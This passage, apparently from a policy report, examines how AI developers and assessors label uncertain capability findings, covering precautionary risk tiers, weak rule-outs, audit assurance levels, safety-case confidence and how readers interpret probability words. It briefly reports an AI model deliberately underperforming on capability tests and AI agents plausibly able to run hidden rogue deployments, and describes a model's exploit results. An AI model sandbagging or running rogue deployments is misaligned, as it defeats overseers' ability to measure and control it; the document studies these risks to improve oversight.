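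| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency against real web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, the two models differ by only three points. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that is about three extra successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the simulated networks was larger and included scenarios that no earlier model had solved. But a scenario counts as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeds, and none of these networks has defenders who could interrupt the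 attack.

Irregular, an outside security company, also got mixed results. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, but solved none of the challenges in a harder test of long attacks under realistic constraints.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored accounts for signs of attacks, and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also redirected high-risk requests to a less capable model.

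In the same system card, OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a level it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. On 20 problems that had each held up an OpenAI project for at least a day, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor. The model therefore has two precautionary classifications and one rule-out across OpenAI's three areas.

### What changed for Astra

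On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It began to impose stricter security, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a finding on 1 September: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

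The August statement had come after only a few days of tests, but by September OpenAI could describe specific results:

- **Known flaws:** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training.
- **Recent flaws:** OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed more recently. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
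- **Real targets:** In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

The attacks on real software probably mattered most, because a working attack on a well-defended product shows that a model can break into one, which a high score on a set of puzzles does not. OpenAI's definition, however, requires a model either to attack "many" such systems or to carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. The attacks on one browser and one operating system are strong evidence of the skill, but someone still had to judge that it extends to many systems.

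On 7 August, OpenAI had begun to act on the possibility of Critical capability, so the September finding changed the evidence behind the tier more than the direction of its precautions. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model "to reach" Critical. In the earlier system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said only that it was treating the models as High.

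### Leaving the question open

An evaluator can also report that a finding is unresolved. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) assessed 18 models from several companies. For biological and chemical risks, the lab was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone", and added that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to say more.

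This is more informative than a yellow rating would have been, because it shows readers that the tests were inconclusive. It also gives them less to act on, but the lab was mostly assessing other companies' products, so it could not have imposed the safeguards for a yellow model anyway. Thirteen of the 18 models were open-source, so people could already run them outside their developers' control.

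### "Reached" and "treated as reached"

Critics object that when someone repeats a precautionary tier without the explanation, readers can't tell it from one based on demonstrated capability. People have repeated both of OpenAI's High classifications this way.

In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the High rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Later in the article, Nolan quoted OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who wrote that the company couldn't say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. Someone who stopped reading after the second paragraph would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had found the model could provide this assistance.

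Like journalists, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped the qualification. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that day that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyber attacks.

A company's obligations can depend on whether a model has reached a tier or is only being treated as if it had. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without fully keeping this promise. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated the model as if it had reached ASL-3. Anthropic gave Lovely a different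 defense, saying that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered specific warning tests. If treating a model as ASL-3 doesn't count as reaching ASL-3, a developer can take credit for caution while avoiding duties that come with the tier.

In all the precautionary cases above, the developers' documents make the distinction clearly, usually near the beginning. But OpenAI's own chief executive leaves it out, so it needs to be in the label. "High (precautionary)" and "High (demonstrated)" would trigger the same safeguards and be much harder to confuse.

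### A tier that every new model gets

By late 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "treated as High" in biology "like other recent models", and it used the same words for its next two coding models. Anthropic has a similar rule for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4. If every new model gets the same tier, an official can't use the tier to compare models or to notice when one is much more dangerous than the last.

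This matters less if the tier is used only to decide on safeguards. Once a company has built its filters, applying them to another model costs less than building them did. A lower c reduces the probability needed to justify precaution, so it may make sense to give the safeguards to every model of similar ability. The tier can serve this purpose without ranking the models, just as a fire code can require sprinklers in every tall building without ranking the buildings.

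Officials who want to compare models need other information, such as the underlying scores or the developer's estimate of how likely it is that each model exceeds the threshold. The next tier up may still distinguish between models, as Critical did for Astra, but only after a large increase in ability.

### Weak rule-outs

Precaution protects people only if developers don't rule out risks too easily. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. He basically agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the relevant thresholds, but wrote that he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He also relied on results from METR and on the assumption that the model was not a big leap from earlier ones.

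The model had passed most of the available tests for automated research, so Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if most respondents thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt pointed out that if a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that alone would be considerable evidence that it might have crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's criterion, the company could still rule out the threshold if nine out of 20 thought so.

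A share of votes isn't a probability, since the nine voters might be badly informed. But if a 2% chance is enough to justify safeguards, ruling out the risk requires showing that the chance is below 2%, and a narrow majority is far from enough to show that.

Greenblatt found similar weaknesses in other areas. In cyber, the model had also passed most of the tests, and the card gave no threshold or argument for its conclusion. To assess whether the model could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, Anthropic relied mainly on a trial in which people used it for text-based tasks, and the result was very close to the limit.

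He wanted longer research tasks that take a person a week or two, a survey of staff who had used the model for more than a week, and outside review of the biology results. He accepted that the problem is partly just difficult, and thought Anthropic was probably mostly doing better than other companies. He thought it would even be reasonable for Anthropic to admit that its evaluations no longer give much assurance, if it has more important work to do.

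A low score can also mislead, by causing a developer to rule out a capability that the model has. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions testing its abilities, for example in biology or chemistry. This did not affect OpenAI's biology classification, because OpenAI was treating the model as High anyway.

### Selective precaution

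A developer that decides case by case when to be cautious can choose caution where it imposes little burden. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology partly because earlier models had been close to the threshold. In cybersecurity, it kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then GPT-5.2-Codex below High, even though it described both as very capable and expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

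There are legitimate reasons to treat the two areas differently. The earlier cyber models had fallen short on at least one of OpenAI's three tests, which gave the company some grounds for a rule-out. A pandemic could also do more damage than a cyber attack, so L may be larger in biology, and a smaller probability would then be enough to act on. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer is acting for these reasons or for convenience unless it says in advance what probability it will act on in each area.

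A developer that treats a model as High as a precaution may also apply only some of that tier's requirements. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 forum post on the model's system card, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the security controls for High models in place. It added that the standard for these controls was so vague that outsiders could hardly check a claim to have met it. A later legal complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex raised the question of which of its own requirements OpenAI had to meet for a model it was treating as High only as a precaution.

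If companies that admit doubt get bad headlines and legal complaints, while those that claim to have ruled out a risk get neither, companies will claim more rule-outs. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, instead praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended the practice to other developers. Critics could also praise such caution and still ask for all the safeguards the tier requires.

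## Grading the evidence and the independence of the assessor

Readers usually have to trust a developer's account of its own tests. Several groups have proposed ways to rate how far that trust is justified. Some proposals rate an outside assessor's inspection, while others rate the published report or the argument behind its conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. A company's own audit department doesn't count as independent enough for any of the levels.

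| Level | Time and access | Deception it could detect | Who should seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and see a little internal information | None that is intentional | All developers of advanced models, as a minimum |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least. Auditors also see some of the model's internals, samples of training logs and decision records, and interview staff | Cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy, but not sophisticated fraud | The leading developers, as a near-term goal |
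| AAL-3 (high) | Several years. Auditors have full access to every model and can examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Nobody yet, though leading developers should run trials |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous. Several separately chosen teams also use tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody yet, but perhaps one day the parties to a US–China safety agreement |

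Brundage and colleagues illustrate an AAL-1 conclusion with a three-week evaluation that "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Auditors at this level take the company's statements largely at face value and may miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get.

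The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Its best guess in January 2026 was that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can, because insiders might have tampered with the monitoring.

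An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead. Auditors might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, while the company also has an internal research model with broader permissions and weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Audits at higher levels are less prone to it because they cover more of the company.

The rules on independence also get stricter with each level. At AAL-1, auditors only have to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, they should also earn their income from a range of clients and wait a while before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay. Otherwise, auditors may go easy on a client to win more work or keep their access, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

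One level therefore covers access, time and independence, though an auditor may rate differently on each. An auditor with full access for three years who earns most of its income from the company would have AAL-3 access but AAL-1 independence. A report that gives only the level would hide this, so it should also state who paid the auditor. A shared standard, AEF-1, already asks evaluators to disclose financial ties, and SecureBio, which tested ChatGPT agent, says its practices build on it.

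### What a level measures

Brundage and colleagues say that a level such as AAL-2 describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Most of their examples are favourable because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes. A company could still advertise an AAL-2 audit as if the level were a safety rating.

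By this definition, a level doesn't measure the effort of the audit or the truth of its findings. In practice, though, higher levels require more access, time and rigorous methods, on the assumption that meeting stricter requirements justifies more confidence. This is usually reasonable, since auditors need to see a system to find its problems. The assumption fails when the available tests are poor, however much access the auditor has.

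The audit's level matters most when the findings are reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 companies are hiding something serious, and that an AAL-3 audit would catch 90 of them. An AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment, so after a clean result the chance that a company is hiding something is still 10%. After a clean AAL-3 audit the chance is about 1%, because only 10 of the 910 companies that pass are hiding something. But if an AAL-1 auditor gets a model to write a working cyber attack, the model can clearly do it, and deeper access would add little.

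The levels have no track record to show how often each one leads to correct conclusions. Brundage and colleagues call them "preliminary sketches" and suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and measuring how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence. Such checks would expose careless work, though two auditors who use the same weak test could agree and both be wrong.

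Some evidence is missing because the company withheld it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can. Otherwise a company might get a better assessment by withholding a damaging document than by handing it over.

### METR's wording and disclosure terms

METR, an outside assessor, concluded in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but not the means to make them "highly robust". A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR also explains the limits of its access in the report.

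"Plausibly" is not on the ICD 203 or IPCC likelihood scales, and METR's summary gives no range for it. One reader might take it to mean 10% and another 60%. The statement about robustness has no such qualifier, so METR was more definite about what the agents could not do than about what they could do.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, makes "highly robust" more concrete by saying that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These conditions are more useful than an adjective because a company can ask whether it would notice enough to start an investigation. They don't cover a medium-sized deployment that nobody was looking for.

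The *Progress Report* also says that METR could state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR's summary of the risk report includes a long note, not found in the *Progress Report*, on how the companies' participation worked. According to the note, METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, an improvement on earlier arrangements. It sent them a draft a week ahead and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

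But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, or silently leave the pilot at any point before approving its release. To keep good relations with them, METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

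METR states that, except where noted, its redactions hide nothing important to its conclusions. This resembles an accountant's qualified opinion. An accountant gives a qualified opinion when a company's accounts are fair except in some particular respect, such as missing records for one warehouse, and must describe the exception. If the problem could undermine the accounts as a whole, the accountant must give an adverse opinion or decline to give any opinion.

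An accountant's qualification can cover evidence the accountant never obtained, but METR's statement covers only information that METR saw and its readers can't see. If a company had kept something important from METR, the statement would still be true. Accountants also follow professional standards for deciding which omissions matter, while METR calls its decision a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not consider important enough to mention in the statement.

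Four companies stayed in METR's pilot, but if a fifth had left after seeing a harsh private report, the public would not know. A listed company in the United States, by contrast, has to announce when it dismisses its auditor or the auditor resigns. METR's terms therefore give a company more power over METR than a listed company has over its auditor. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, though that may be too pessimistic, since companies also gain credibility from taking part.

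This exercise does not fit neatly into any of the four AALs. METR looked at each company's internal use of AI as a whole, which is typical of AAL-2, but relied on the companies for much of its information, which is closer to AAL-1. Its access also varied between the four companies, and a single level for all of them would hide those differences. At Anthropic, for example, one METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company to test its monitoring software, in a separate project whose findings METR included.

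METR has also graded the support for another organisation's conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a judgement about the argument, and the risk could still be very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published both an original and an updated review. An appendix covers the differences, so an official can see which objections applied to which version.

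### Reports that readers can grade themselves

Most readers will never have an auditor's access, but a detailed report lets them form their own view of the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a checklist of 28 items for reports on chemical and biological tests. It asks for the following:

- **Threat:** the danger the test is about, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer.
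- **Test:** the number and type of questions, how testers scored them, and how they checked the scoring.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to bring out its ability.
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** human scores and how the developer recruited the people, or a reason for having none.
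- **Interpretation:** how the evidence supports the conclusion, what would have disproved it, what the developer expects from models in the near future, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

STREAM's items on interpretation are especially useful for grading a conclusion. A conclusion of "low risk" deserves less trust if the staff had only two days to study the results and a third of them disagreed. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly documenting a bad test.

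Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from the spring of 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. When each item was judged by its best example in any of the three reports, developers at least partly met 16 of 23 items and fully met eight. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete results that would have disproved its conclusion.

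All three reports came out before STREAM, so they could not have followed it. They were among the most detailed of their time, and the typical report was probably worse. The three scorers had helped write STREAM and found that applying it took some subjective judgement. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences and invited the companies to object.

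One missing detail can change what a score appears to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, but readers also needed to know that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models.

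Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart shows steady improvement but not how the model compares with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One human score came from a harder version of the virology test than the one Gemini took, so that comparison favours the model.

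Evaluation Cards, by Ghosh and colleagues, collects published results automatically, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It has one display mode for researchers and one for people in policy. The cards show policy readers whether a score came from the developer or an outsider, whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, and whether other testers got a different score. The system also traces headline figures to their source. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark to one set of advanced questions, one publisher and one scoring rule.

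For the median benchmark, the system found only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for, though some of the rest may exist in places it doesn't search. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. As noted in the first section, only a small minority of results have a second reporter, so readers usually can't tell whether another organisation would get a similar score. In matched pairs of reports on the same result, outside testers gave the settings needed to repeat the test 16.6% of the time, while developers never did.

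### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on how much confidence such an argument deserves. Their example concludes that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk, because the model lacks the ability to do harm. They used an existing method called Assurance 2.0, which works roughly as follows:

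1. The developer divides the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on specific evidence, and checks that the main claim follows if they are all true.
2. Critics inside and outside the company look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. The developer answers them or changes the argument.
3. Assessors estimate the probability that each part of the argument holds.
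4. They combine these estimates into a level of confidence in the main claim.

A short cyber argument might have three steps. The tests brought out the model's full hacking ability, poor results on the tests mean that it couldn't help with real attacks, and it can't carry out any new kind of attack that the tests don't cover. Assume that assessors give each step a 90% chance of being right and that the steps are independent. The argument needs all three, so its overall confidence is

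0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

A conclusion can have more than a one in four chance of lacking adequate support even if the report calls each step "very likely". With seven steps at 90% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%.

The "sum of doubts" method doesn't require the steps to be independent. It subtracts the total doubt from 100%, so three steps with 10% doubt each give 70%. This is the lowest possible figure, and it applies if no two steps ever fail together. If all three always fail together, for example because the model deliberately underperforms in every test, the figure is 90%. So anyone who assigns 90% to each step should have between 70% and 90% confidence in the whole argument.

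Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a seven-part fragment of a safety case. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubt that assessors could often justify such high confidence, especially for claims about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

Their calculation assumes that every part has to hold. A developer can reach higher confidence by making separate arguments for the same conclusion, provided they rest on different evidence. If two independent arguments each have 73% confidence and either would be enough, the chance that both fail is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, so confidence in the conclusion is about 93%.

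A figure of 73% confidence in a safety argument does not mean that the model has a 27% chance of causing harm, because the model may be safe even if the argument is flawed. Barrett and colleagues compare the figure to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunny days are right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, and a forecast may itself include a probability.

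A developer can get higher confidence by claiming less, as with the climate findings that Bradley and colleagues discuss. "The chance of cyber damage above $10 billion is at most 1%" is easier to support than "the model poses no cyber risk". It is probably also more useful to an official, who can judge whether 1% is acceptable.

The probabilities for the individual steps still have to come from someone's judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read one another's reasoning and revise. Barrett and colleagues tested a version that uses language models in place of the experts. An outsider can rerun this version, which is rarely possible with a human panel, but the models may share mistakes that rerunning it would only reproduce.

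Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying improved the safety case. Even rough numbers can show where more work would help. If three steps have 99%, 95% and 80% confidence, the combined confidence is about 75%. Making the first step certain raises this to only 76%, while raising the last step to 95% brings it to 89%. A list of defeaters is useful even without numbers because, like GRADE's reasons for lowering a grade, it gives a critic specific points to dispute.

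### Larger safety margins for undisclosed facts

Assessors often have low confidence because a company hasn't told them enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes requiring larger safety buffers from developers that disclose less about the AI systems they use internally. The idea borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Assessors would give each uncertain factor a best estimate and a range, with a wider range where the company disclosed less. They would then use the cautious end of the range to set the size of the buffer, which would take the form of extra testing, isolation or limits on use.

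One of the measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores from 0 to 1, one for autonomy and one for reach (how many systems and people the model can affect). In Mehta's invented example, training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy (range 0.55–0.85) and 0.15 for reach (range 0.10–0.25).

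| Figures used | Calculation | Result | Top tier (5 × 10²⁵ or more)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Cautious ends | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Fully describing the tools the model could use would not necessarily have lowered the company's tier. Mehta attributes the higher tier to partial disclosure, which widened the range for autonomy. But if full disclosure had confirmed an autonomy score of 0.70, the cautious figure for reach would still give 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is in the top tier. To get a lower tier, the company would have to narrow the range for reach as well, or show that autonomy was below about 0.67. A range can also be wide because nobody knows the answer, and the company may then be placed in a higher tier because of uncertainty that it cannot remove.

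Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. It discounts hours by testers who depend on the company or have limited access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside testers it hired | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

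Only 588 of the 1,680 hours count, and the example requires 1,000 for a model in the top tier. The company could make up the shortfall with 1,030 more hours from the institute at its current access, or 412 more with full access. This would give the company a clear reason to give the institute more access, which a simple count of hours would not.

The result depends heavily on the weights, which Mehta describes as illustrative placeholders. If an hour by the company's own staff counted for 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass. The choice between these weights is a judgment about how independent a company's employees are, and measurement can't settle it.

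Mehta anticipates the objection that such metrics are "estimates layered on estimates", and that ratios and tiers could make guesses look rigorous and so give false assurance. Companies would also have a reason to argue for favourable scores, just as banks chose convenient assumptions for their own risk models. Mehta therefore proposes that assessors use standard tables for autonomy and reach, and that companies publish the standard score next to their own so that outsiders can see the difference.

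Mehta's main reply is that the metrics are a starting point for measurement, and that pilot exercises would calibrate them and could prove them wrong. Assessors would have to write down their estimates, connect them to specific controls and let outsiders review them, which would make the judgements easier to challenge. But the paper contains no experiments, so it can't show whether models that need larger buffers under this system are more dangerous.

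## What readers take the words to mean

Sherman Kent asked each of his colleagues what they meant by "a serious possibility." Psychologists have since asked thousands of people what probabilities they take such phrases to mean in sentences from climate and intelligence reports. Their answers often differ a lot from the official numbers, and printing those numbers beside the words reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

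### Climate reports

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves will become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

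One group saw only the words. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of numbers beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

Readers' best estimates fell outside the official ranges 53% of the time when the text had no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. The median estimates were as follows.

| Word | Official range | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, numbers in the text |
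|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Averaged over these four words, 6% of readers' ranges lay wholly inside the official range without the table, and 13.5% with it.

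Some of the trouble with "unlikely" may come from the test. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough with negative words, and most of those four contain a double negative. In one, it is "unlikely" that future cyclones "will not become more intense". A reader who misses the "not" could easily give a high number.

Budescu and other colleagues later ran a larger version in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses to eight sentences. One group read the words and could consult the table of definitions, and the other saw the official range beside every word. Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) reported that 27% of answers in the first group and 40% in the second matched the official meaning. For the two extreme terms, the share roughly doubled, from under 20% to between 30% and 40%. According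 to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers put "very likely" at around 70%.

In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readings differed much more from the official ranges than British readings did. Printing the numbers made readings in different languages more alike.

Oddly, most people who could see "greater than 90%" on the page still gave an answer that didn't match it. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some people may have let their own opinions about the climate affect their answers, although the instructions asked only what the IPCC authors meant. If so, some of these readers understood the number but didn't believe it, and clearer wording would not change their minds.

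N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need to change the terms. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had raised a serious objection. This is weak evidence, because people who misread a word usually don't notice. But his reply points to a limit of these studies, which tested the public and not the officials the IPCC writes for.

### Intelligence reports

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, did a similar experiment with the terms in ICD 203, the US intelligence directive. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed each one eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats.

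Their main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
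| Definition appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. Even among people who opened the table, the average overlap was just 44%.

Readers did much better here than in the climate studies, even without help, probably partly because the ICD 203 ranges are closer to ordinary usage. The median reading of "very likely" in the first climate experiment, 86%, falls outside the IPCC's range but inside ICD 203's range of 80–95%. Wintle and colleagues also blame the IPCC's overlapping ranges, which leave readers unsure whether "likely" stops at 90% or goes up to 100%.

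Readers disagreed more about the negative words than the positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". This matters for AI reports because their most important claims are often that some harm is unlikely.

An institution could also change its definitions to fit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that organisations' word lists vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. They asked people what the words meant to them and set the boundaries between terms where the readings agreed best. Boundaries based on American readers matched about 40% of Australian and British readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges.

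That gain is about as large as the gain from printing numbers, but it has a drawback. Most people use "very likely" loosely, so a definition that matches their usage has to cover a wide range. An author with strong evidence for 97% would then have no ordinary phrase to distinguish it from 85%.

### Confidence grades

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. They contacted the scientists in 2018, and 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The scientists gave a probability range for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each combined with "high confidence" or "medium confidence". They saw every combination both on its own and in a sentence from an IPCC report.

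| Combination | Share of ranges inside the official one |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Under the IPCC's rules, "likely" means at least 66% whatever the confidence level. But when "medium confidence" was added, the scientists' probability ranges widened and moved towards 50%. They were treating the confidence grade partly as a correction to the probability.

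Readers have some reason to lower a probability that comes with a weak confidence grade, since a probability based on thin evidence deserves less trust. But they may count the same doubt twice. Suppose an author's models give 80%, and the author lowers this to 70% because the models are crude, then adds "medium confidence". A reader who takes that phrase as a reason to lower the estimate again may end up at 60%.

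Readers may also be unsure which claim a grade refers to. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) discusses an IPCC sentence stating that the warming needed to cross climate tipping points is uncertain, and that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to the second claim or to both. A system card that puts one grade at the end of a paragraph about biology, cyber and autonomy would be ambiguous in the same way.

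Whether stated confidence changes decisions depends on what "confidence" means, and people often struggle to define it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, split it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. In their first experiment, each part had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In the second, people without experience in assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when they made political forecasts.

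The third meaning is the one that mattered to the official in the first section, who had to decide whether to wait for another month of tests. Unreliable evidence is no reason to wait if nobody can collect anything better. Friedman and Zeckhauser's results suggest that readers can use these distinctions. But "moderate confidence" alone doesn't show which of the three the author is unsure about, so the author has to give the reason for the grade.

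### What rounding costs

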